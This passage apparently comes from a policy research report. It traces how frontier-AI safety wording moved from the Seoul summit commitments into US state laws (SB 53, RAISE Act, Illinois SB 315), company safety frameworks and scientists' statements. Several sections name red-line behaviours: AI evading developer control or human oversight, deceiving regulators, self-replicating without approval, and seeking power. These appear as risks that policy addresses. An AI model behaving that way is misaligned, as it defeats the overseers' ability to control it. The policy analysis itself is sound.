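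Unlike the summit definition, California's compute threshold still covers a model that has fallen far behind its competitors and excludes a leading model trained with less compute. To limit this difference, legislators required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year any changes needed to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That phrase means roughly what the summits meant by "frontier", but for now only the compute threshold determines whether a company has duties.

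Some definitions in California's law use international wording. Its drafters almost certainly took the definition of "foundation model", directly or through another document, from the European Parliament rather than a summit. In June 2023 Parliament proposed defining such a model as one trained on broad data at scale, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". EU negotiators later dropped the term, and the final AI Act refers to "distinct" tasks. California's definition has the same three parts as Parliament's, in the same order, and keeps the more unusual word "distinctive". The law also defines an AI model in much the same words that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses for an AI system.

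For a risk to count as catastrophic in California, the possible harm must exceed the minimum of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and must also come from one of three kinds of behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
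- evading the control of the developer or user

A chemical attack that could harm at most 40 people would not meet the law's minimum unless it could also cause enough property damage. Biased decisions would not qualify, no matter how many people they affected. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form.

Governments had also singled out weapons and the evasion of human oversight in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but they set no threshold for deaths. President Biden's 2023 executive order and several company frameworks had similar lists, so the overlap doesn't identify any one source for the state laws.

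### How New York and Illinois copied California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The original act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. According to Cooley, it required a "safety and security protocol" and yearly audits, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 1047, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made from them by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one.

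The amendments that Governor Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced most of New York's original text with California's. New York's protocol became a "frontier AI framework", and "critical harm" became "catastrophic risk". According to Cooley, the legislators copied California's framework requirements and took its definition of a frontier model "nearly verbatim". They also dropped the audits, the ban on release and the clause on distillation.

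California and New York influenced each other's laws. The California committee added a 24-hour deadline for reporting emergencies partly because of New York's 72-hour reporting rule. New York then adopted the same deadline, in the same words, for incidents that pose an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and kept its 72-hour rule for other incidents. New York also set higher penalties for repeat violations and required large developers to file disclosure statements with a regulator. It removed its special protections for whistleblowers, which California has.

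Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says the legislature largely modelled it on the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law to use "the same core regulatory template". The main addition is a yearly independent audit. SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and the July draft of SB 53 had all included this requirement, but legislators or governors rejected it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as New York's.

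Bills in Massachusetts and Michigan were still pending in June 2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

| State | Status | Relation to California's law |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The model for the others |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely rewritten to match |
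| Illinois, SB 315 | Most duties begin 1 January 2027, audits in 2028 | Closely follows it, plus audits |
| Massachusetts, S. 2630 | Pending in June 2026 | Same compute, revenue and casualty thresholds |
| Michigan, H.B. 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Covers companies by what they spend on compute; requires audits |

Michigan's bill looks more like New York's original RAISE Act than like California's law. It covers developers that spent over $5 million on computing for one model and over $100 million in total, the same figures the original RAISE Act used to define a large developer.

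### Why three laws may count as one adoption

Statutes in three large states, California, New York and Illinois, now contain the term "frontier model." New York and Illinois could have copied the idea from California, whether California's drafters took it from the Seoul summit or from somewhere else, so counting the three statutes as separate evidence that summit language spread would be a mistake.

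Suppose a clause is ten times as likely to appear in a state law if its drafters used the Seoul commitments. If three states wrote the clause independently, the odds of Seoul's influence would rise by a factor of 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000. If two of the states copied the first, the odds would rise only tenfold. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in the 1880s that customs shared by neighbouring societies may have a single origin.

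The laws should still count separately for other purposes, because each legislature chose to adopt the rules and each law adds enforcement by another state. Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). The clauses that one state added or changed, such as the Illinois audits, are also separate evidence of where that state's ideas came from. None of the known additions in New York or Illinois points to a summit text.

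CSIS suggests that SB 53 created a "lock-in effect". Once California had enacted this law, which was less controversial than SB 1047, legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly brought their bills closer to it. They had a practical reason to do so, because a company already complying with California's law would find it harder to object to the same duties elsewhere.

### The CSIS comparison of nine frameworks

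The CSIS study compared nine texts. Six were state bills: SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts bills. The others were the safety chapter of the EU code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a transparency law that Anthropic proposed in July 2025. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' policies because Anthropic wrote it for legislators while they were discussing the state bills. The study examined which measures each text contained and which models and risks it covered, as of June 2026.

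| Measure | Where CSIS found it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, published at least in part | All nine |
| Risk assessment and safeguards | All nine |
| Security measures, such as protecting model weights | All but Anthropic's proposal |
| Whistleblower protections | All but the Seoul commitments and the final RAISE Act |
| Compulsory outside audits or evaluations | SB 1047, Illinois, Michigan; the EU code, with exceptions |
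| Ability to shut a model down completely | SB 1047 only |

CSIS concluded that the state bills and the EU's rules take largely the same approach to governing frontier models but differ in which models and harms they cover. Most of the state bills use a threshold of 10^26 operations, which CSIS traces to Biden's executive order. The EU's rules also apply to smaller models. No state bill covers harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation, but the EU's code does.

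The companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit agreed on a procedure, but each could decide for itself which capabilities and levels of risk mattered. Legislators who wanted enforceable rules therefore had to find numbers and definitions elsewhere. In California, they used the executive order's compute threshold and wrote their own list of catastrophic harms.

Several of the nine texts were not written independently, so their agreement is less significant than it seems. Wiener wrote two of the bills, New York rewrote its act to match one of them, and the Illinois legislature used the California and New York laws as models. The California committee cited Anthropic's proposal as the source for a revenue threshold. CSIS attributes the similarities to the same people and organisations working on several texts at once. Some of the shared measures, such as risk assessment, are also too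 general to be evidence of borrowing.

CSIS reported that by May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, had identified only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS inferred that SB 53 would cover only their developers, xAI and OpenAI. That list is probably too short, because companies often don't disclose how much compute they use. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names both Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered by the Illinois law, whose thresholds closely follow California's.

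### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one. In 2025 it considered and then dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. President Trump signed an executive order that December creating a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would block state laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. CSIS found that the draft's section on frontier AI uses the same main elements as the state bills.

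Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, model reports, independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), Obernolte says the bill would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", the term that California and New York use. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules.

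Neither proposal had become law by the end of July 2026, so the state laws still stood. If Congress overrides them, companies may no longer have to follow the state rules, but the federal law could keep much of California's approach. That approach would then apply nationwide, but the federal law would not be another independent example of borrowing from the summits.

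## Company safety frameworks before and after Seoul

California's legislators took the idea of capability thresholds for their bill from safety frameworks that AI companies had already published. Only three companies had such a framework before the Seoul summit, but twelve had one by December 2025. Five of the additional companies published theirs in early February 2025, as the deadline they had accepted in Seoul arrived. Their Seoul commitments probably explain that timing, but much of the new frameworks' wording seems to come from other sources.

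### The eight Seoul pledges

The Seoul text groups the pledges under three aims: managing risk (I to V), accountability (VI) and transparency (VII and VIII). The table summarizes each pledge in AGORA's copy and notes what it leaves to the company's discretion.

| Pledge | What the companies promised | What the company can decide |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess a model's risks throughout its life, considering its capabilities, its setting and how well safeguards work | Whether to assess before and during training |
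| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close each model is to them | How to define the thresholds and where to put them |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk within the thresholds | Which safeguards are good enough |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it | How much risk remains after safeguards |
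| V | Keep investing in better methods, and take account of best practice, international standards and science | How much to invest |
| VI | Follow pledges I to V, with internal governance, assigned roles and sufficient resources | What counts as sufficient |
| VII | Tell the public how they carry out the pledges, and share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments | What is too risky or commercially sensitive to publish |
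| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to judge the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it | Whether to involve outsiders at all |

Pledge II concerns thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A company can therefore still release a model that crosses a threshold if it adequately mitigates the risks. For example, it might think it intolerable to release an unprotected model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, but release the same model after adding filters and stronger security.

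The words "would be deemed" don't specify who decides. Companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and follow any relevant international agreements those governments have joined. They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, but the final choice is still theirs. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects to leaving this choice to companies. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and bases what is tolerable on society's current values. Singhal argues that company frameworks instead let the developer whose conduct is in question decide what is tolerable.

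The Seoul companies could define thresholds in several ways, as long as someone could check whether a model had crossed them, and most defined them by capability. Pistillo describes capability levels as a proxy for risk, because the companies presume that a model with certain abilities is unacceptably dangerous without safeguards. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, for example, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) treats such thresholds as the upper limit of the risk Anthropic would accept under its existing safeguards. Pledge II calls for companies to explain how they define their thresholds, but the analysis found that Anthropic had not done so and had shared its list of specific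 worrying capabilities only with selected organisations.

### Who published a framework

The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by the non-profit that first proposed responsible scaling, shows which companies had published one by December 2025.

| Record | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
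|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before the summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | None |
| Published between the summit and the Paris deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
| Published a final version later, or by December 2025 | xAI | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

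Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework, including 10 of the original 16. xAI released a draft in February 2025 and finished its framework that August. IBM summarized its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

The sources disagree about the safety framework of Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records it as published and partly implemented. But the institute's comparison of companies' risk governance from the same month lists dated frameworks for five companies and none for Z.ai. METR's entry is probably more reliable for a public document.

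Six of the original signatories that had no framework in May 2024 published one by the deadline. Naver published in 2024, and the other five waited until the last days. AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) dates Meta's framework to 3 February. The Seoul deadline explains the February rush. The EU was also drafting a requirement for frameworks that winter, but that doesn't explain the timing, because its duties for these models would not begin until August 2025.

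Comparing signatories with companies that never signed is less informative. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign, and the Future of Life Institute lists no framework for either, but companies already inclined to publish were probably also more willing to sign. Magic, for example, published its policy in 2024 and signed the commitments afterwards. Signing also did not guarantee good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave three companies failing grades: DeepSeek, which had not signed, and xAI and Mistral, which had. Mistral came last. The index covers much more than frameworks, so this is only a rough comparison.

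### What the new frameworks contained

In August 2024 METR described the features the three earliest frameworks shared. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) looked in all twelve frameworks for nine elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting deployment or development, and a timetable for testing.

| Company | Elements present, out of nine |
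|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | 9 |
| G42, Meta, Microsoft | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 |
| Magic | 7 |
| xAI | 6 |
| Naver, Nvidia | 5 |
| Cohere | 4 |

The three oldest frameworks were likely to score well on this count because METR's original comparison covered those three. The count also doesn't measure how strict each element is. Even so, three newer frameworks closely matched the originals in structure, containing every element METR had found in them.

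Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, according to METR. This doesn't necessarily break pledge II, which permits other kinds of threshold. Cohere's framework deals more with malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination than with catastrophes. The Seoul text committed companies to frameworks "focused on severe risks" but did not define a severe risk, so Cohere could argue that these harms qualify.

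The threshold passages in five of the new frameworks show where some of the language came from.

| Framework | How it defines thresholds | Similar wording in an older company framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | By capability: "Critical Capability Thresholds" | Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" |
| G42 | By capability, for biological threats and cyberattacks | Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds" |
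| Microsoft | By capability, then sorted into low, medium, high or critical risk | OpenAI's scale from low to critical |
| Meta, 2025 version | By outcome: whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | No close match |
| Naver | No capability thresholds; sets conditions for halting deployment | No close match |

None of the threshold passages that METR quotes from Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft mentions Seoul or describes a risk as intolerable. These companies may acknowledge the Seoul commitments elsewhere in their frameworks, but they seem to have taken their technical terms from other companies' policies. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds", for instance, differs by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels".

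The pledges also name no particular danger, so companies had to get their lists elsewhere. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common dangers on these lists. The first two were already in the White House commitments and the earliest frameworks.

Even when a company cites Seoul, the citation can mislead readers about where its policy came from. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments as a "related" commitment beside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The listing shows that Anthropic thinks the policy helps to fulfil the commitments, but it isn't evidence that the policy came from them, because the policy is eight months older.

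### How outsiders graded the companies

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, graded the 16 original signatories on whether they had kept their Seoul promise by 10 February 2025. In a press release nine days later, it announced that Anthropic had the highest grade in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, a B-, and that six companies had received an F (The Midas Project, 2025). Six of the original signatories had published no framework for severe risks, and they were probably much the same companies that received an F.

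According to the tracker, ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. One of them, Meta, had published a framework a week before the deadline, so fewer than ten had published nothing. The tracker describes the risk thresholds as vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

SaferAI, another non-profit, used a more demanding standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a quotation and a reason for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

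They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion. If one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%. For the real frameworks, the peer ceiling was 54%, three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
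|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap was widest for governance, where companies can copy arrangements other industries already use. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The top scores were lowest for risk analysis, which suggests that no company has worked out how to do it well.

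Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This makes it difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, which the Seoul companies had agreed should be possible. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the eight Seoul pledges. The study criticizes this and similar phrases because they leave outsiders unable to predict what a company will do.

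These percentages don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, since the companies never promised to meet aviation standards. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also scored what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed document could score higher than a careful one with a thin document.

Wang and colleagues scored companies on public evidence of what they had done to meet the White House commitments. The average score was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%, and early signatories tended to do better than later ones. For six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks, so it was possible to keep most of the promises and show this publicly.

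A high score doesn't show that a promise changed what a company did, because the company might have done the same work anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report soon after signing what they have done to meet each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made a difference. The White House set up no way to monitor companies' progress on their commitments, and the Seoul text provides none beyond the companies' own publications.

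### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed in Seoul, although the organisers had approached others before the summit. Seven months later, 17 Chinese developers, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed separate Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments.

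Singer (2025) concluded in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired this text, because the two make similar promises, sometimes in identical language. But most of the shared promises predate the Seoul summit.

| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
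| Reporting capabilities and limitations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research on risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using AI on global challenges | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal structures for safety | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Safeguards for open-source models | No | No | Yes |

The first four subjects come from Seoul's list of best practices, most of which its drafters had copied from the White House. The Chinese drafters could have used either text. They left out the thresholds, Seoul's main addition, and promised only to define "realistic" risk baselines. The commitments are in Chinese, so any claim of identical language also depends on the translation.

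The circumstances support Singer's conclusion more strongly than the wording does. Chinese companies knew about the Seoul commitments because the organisers had invited them to sign, and Zhipu signed both texts. Singer also describes a pattern of China launching its own version of an international project shortly before or after engaging with the original. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration.

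Singer suggests that Chinese officials may have seen red lines as too restrictive when they wanted AI to lift the economy. The Chinese text does go further on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and on open-source models, which matter more to companies such as DeepSeek.

The commitments could also matter more in China than voluntary pledges do elsewhere. The industry alliance behind them takes guidance from the industry ministry, and the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations formed a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

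### New titles and new thresholds in 2025 and 2026

The four best-known frameworks have all changed since the Paris deadline. The last column gives the versions that Singhal cited in November 2026.

| Company | First framework | Version cited in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Same title, version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Same title, version 2, April 2025 |
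| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | Same title, version 3.0, September 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, version 2.1, October 2026 |

The second version of OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. "High" capabilities significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and a model that has them needs safeguards before release. "Critical" capabilities create a new kind of threat, and a model that has them needs safeguards during development too. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added scenarios in which a model interferes with attempts to direct, change or shut it down.

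Anthropic made the largest change of approach. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was still a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic won't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own because, as *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains, if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The company now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments".

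*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that, by July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

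Anthropic's thresholds no longer depend on capability alone. One covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for sabotage. Another would apply if AI appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The Seoul text already allowed thresholds based on the setting in which a model is used or on other risk factors, but the early frameworks made little use of this option.

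Meta moved in a similar direction on 8 April 2026, when *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* announced a rewritten framework. The *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the abilities that could cause them, on the grounds that the outcomes will change less than the technology. It adds loss of control to the dangers it covers. Meta's thresholds now generally depend on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, rather than how far it would "uniquely enable" one. The older wording, which remains only in part of the test for critical risk, could have let Meta discount a dangerous ability that rival models already had. However, the instruction at the highest threshold is now "Develop with Mitigations", whereas in the 2025 framework Meta promised to stop development if it could not mitigate the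 risk.

### How the law began to shape company wording

Large developers covered by California's law must follow the frameworks they publish or risk a fine, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to leave ambitious goals out of their frameworks.

Anthropic now uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. With the framework, on 19 December 2025, it became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company says it separated the two documents to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures.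 A footnote in that policy gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definition to the compliance documents.

The compliance framework covers cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; and harmful manipulation. These are essentially the four risks that the EU code requires its signatories to address. Manipulation is not on California's list of catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold for it. Since Anthropic signed the EU code, the code is the most likely reason the framework covers manipulation.

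Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, ten weeks after the final EU code used the same term. Google had signed the code, so it had good reason to match the code's list. But the phrase is fairly ordinary, and AI researchers had been studying manipulation for years, so this is weaker evidence of the code's influence than Anthropic's use of all four items on the list.

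Meta refused to sign the EU code, PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* (2025) reported, citing legal uncertainties. Its April 2026 framework contains several close matches with California's law instead:

- Employees will be able to report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" if it stems from a catastrophic risk. SB 53's protections for whistleblowers use the same ten words, followed by "resulting from a catastrophic risk".
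- Meta plans to send regular updates "to the person who made the disclosure". SB 53 has the same phrase but requires the updates every month.
- Meta will assess catastrophic risk from its internal use of models and give "relevant authorities" a summary where appropriate. SB 53 requires large developers to send such summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Federal whistleblower law contains an older phrase similar to the ten-word one, "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Meta's text uses California's word order and, like California's, has "the" before "public". That wording and the reference to catastrophic risk make SB 53 almost certainly the source.

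California's legislators chose the name "frontier AI framework" seven months after Meta first used it. Meta removed "frontier" from its framework's title seven months after the law passed, but still used "Frontier AI" throughout the text.

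## Scientists' statements and the International AI Safety Report

Much of the wording in laws and company frameworks came from governments, companies, and other laws and frameworks, but very little came from the joint statements that AI scientists published in the same years. Legislators mainly cited the scientists' work as a reason to act.

### What the scientists asked for

| Text | Who wrote or signed it | What it asked for |
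|---|---|---|
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | Scientists and the heads of leading AI companies | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Over 300 public figures and 90 organisations | An international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, five since October 2023 | Small groups of Chinese and Western experts | Specific limits and rules, different each time |
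| Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026 | Over 100 contributors from 13 countries (2026) | Research on particular safety problems |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 and February 2026 | Independent writers; over 30 countries and organisations nominated advisers | No particular policy |

The extinction-risk statement and the call for red lines are short public appeals. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories of the first included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader of Meta. The extinction statement named no measure that a legislature could copy. California's legislators later set the threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction.

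Experts negotiated the texts of the International Dialogues and the Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started the dialogues in 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* records that participants at the first meeting warned of "uncontrolled frontier AI development" and "unacceptable risks to humanity". At the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, participants spent three days on a statement about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

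Singapore's government organised the meetings behind the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include staff of AI companies, national safety institutes and the EU's AI Office. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call it "not a policy document", but they sort their priorities by policy area to help officials. They argue that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't help much unless developers have stronger reasons to use them.

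The International AI Safety Report is a review of evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with full discretion over its content. Their list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States. They narrowed the subject to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the first edition had covered. To explain the new focus, they quoted the Bletchley Declaration's passage on the "frontier". This is a clear case of a summit text shaping a later document, although that document is not a law.

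Agreement among these five sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio and Russell signed or helped to produce all of them.

### The Beijing red lines and the Seoul ministers

Of all these texts, the statement from the second International Dialogue most closely resembles one that governments later signed. Twenty-four experts signed it in Beijing in March 2024, including British government officials and people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and ByteDance, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Ten weeks later, ministers in Seoul described two kinds of severe risk in paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of their statement.

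| Subject | Beijing, March 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 | Older source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Substantially helping "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the weapons conventions | Meaningfully helping "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons | UN resolution of 2004; US executive order of 2023 |
| Deception | Misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines | One way of evading human oversight | US executive order |
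| Replication | Copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Replicating and adapting "without explicit human approval or permission" | Evaluation research and White House commitments, 2023 |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Not in these paragraphs | White House commitments |
| Power seeking | Unduly increasing its own power and influence | Not in these paragraphs | Earlier AI safety research |

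The ministers seem to have taken their paragraph on weapons from arms-control law. They referred to a model that could help with the "development, production, acquisition or use" of such weapons, "as well as their means of delivery", and cited UN Security Council *Resolution 1540 (2004)* in the next sentence. That resolution forbids states to support non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons "and their means of delivery". The Beijing signatories used neither "non-state" nor "means of delivery". Their red line also covered helping governments, which the ministers' paragraph does not mention.

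The paragraph on oversight resembles a clause in President Biden's executive order about evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". The American telecommunications agency NTIA reproduces that clause. In Seoul, ministers described a model's ability to "evade human oversight", by deception among other means. The scientists in Beijing gave deception a narrower meaning. They worried about a system that could consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other red lines, because nobody could then enforce those lines.

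### Four shared words

The strongest sign that the ministers used the Beijing text is that both groups wrote "without explicit human approval" about the same danger. A computer search for similar passages would probably miss this match because the two passages have little other wording in common. The Beijing sentence on replication contains 15 three-word sequences, and the Seoul clause, from "autonomous" to "permission", contains nine. They share two, for a Jaccard similarity of 2/22, or 0.09.

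The ministers could have borrowed the phrase, because British officials had signed the Beijing statement and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. But two drafters could also have arrived at it separately, since it is short and uses ordinary words. Any ban on models copying themselves also needs an exception of this kind, because companies copy their own models onto new servers every day.

Most of the rest of paragraph 1.4 comes from research on testing models. The ministers wrote of "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term ARC Evals, now METR, had used in 2023 for a model's ability to obtain resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems. They also wrote of a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. Shevlane and colleagues had based their May 2023 paper on the same distinction, recommending one set of tests for what a model can do and another for its propensity to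 use those abilities for harm. The Beijing signatories had used a looser version, writing of a system's "likelihood or capability" to cross a red line.

Both groups therefore probably drew on the same evaluation research, which would explain most of the overlap between their texts. Without the Beijing meeting, the ministers would probably have written much the same two paragraphs, perhaps with a different condition on replication.

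The Seoul ministers did not adopt the Beijing signatories' demands. The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. They also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. The ministers did not require this proof, and they treated help with weapons and evasion of oversight as risks to assess rather than ban. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from IDAIS's next dialogue, in Venice, repeated the demand for proof and added that the proof should satisfy domestic authorities.

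### How California's legislators used the Report

At the Seoul summit, national leaders declared they would use assessments such as the Report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate", according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A state legislature that had not signed anything at the summit made one of the clearest uses of the Report.

On the first page of its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection addressed the objection that there was too little evidence of danger to justify regulation. It answered with a passage from the Report, which it introduced as the work of a team led by one of the "godfathers of AI". According to the passage, early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared or even make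 mitigation impossible".

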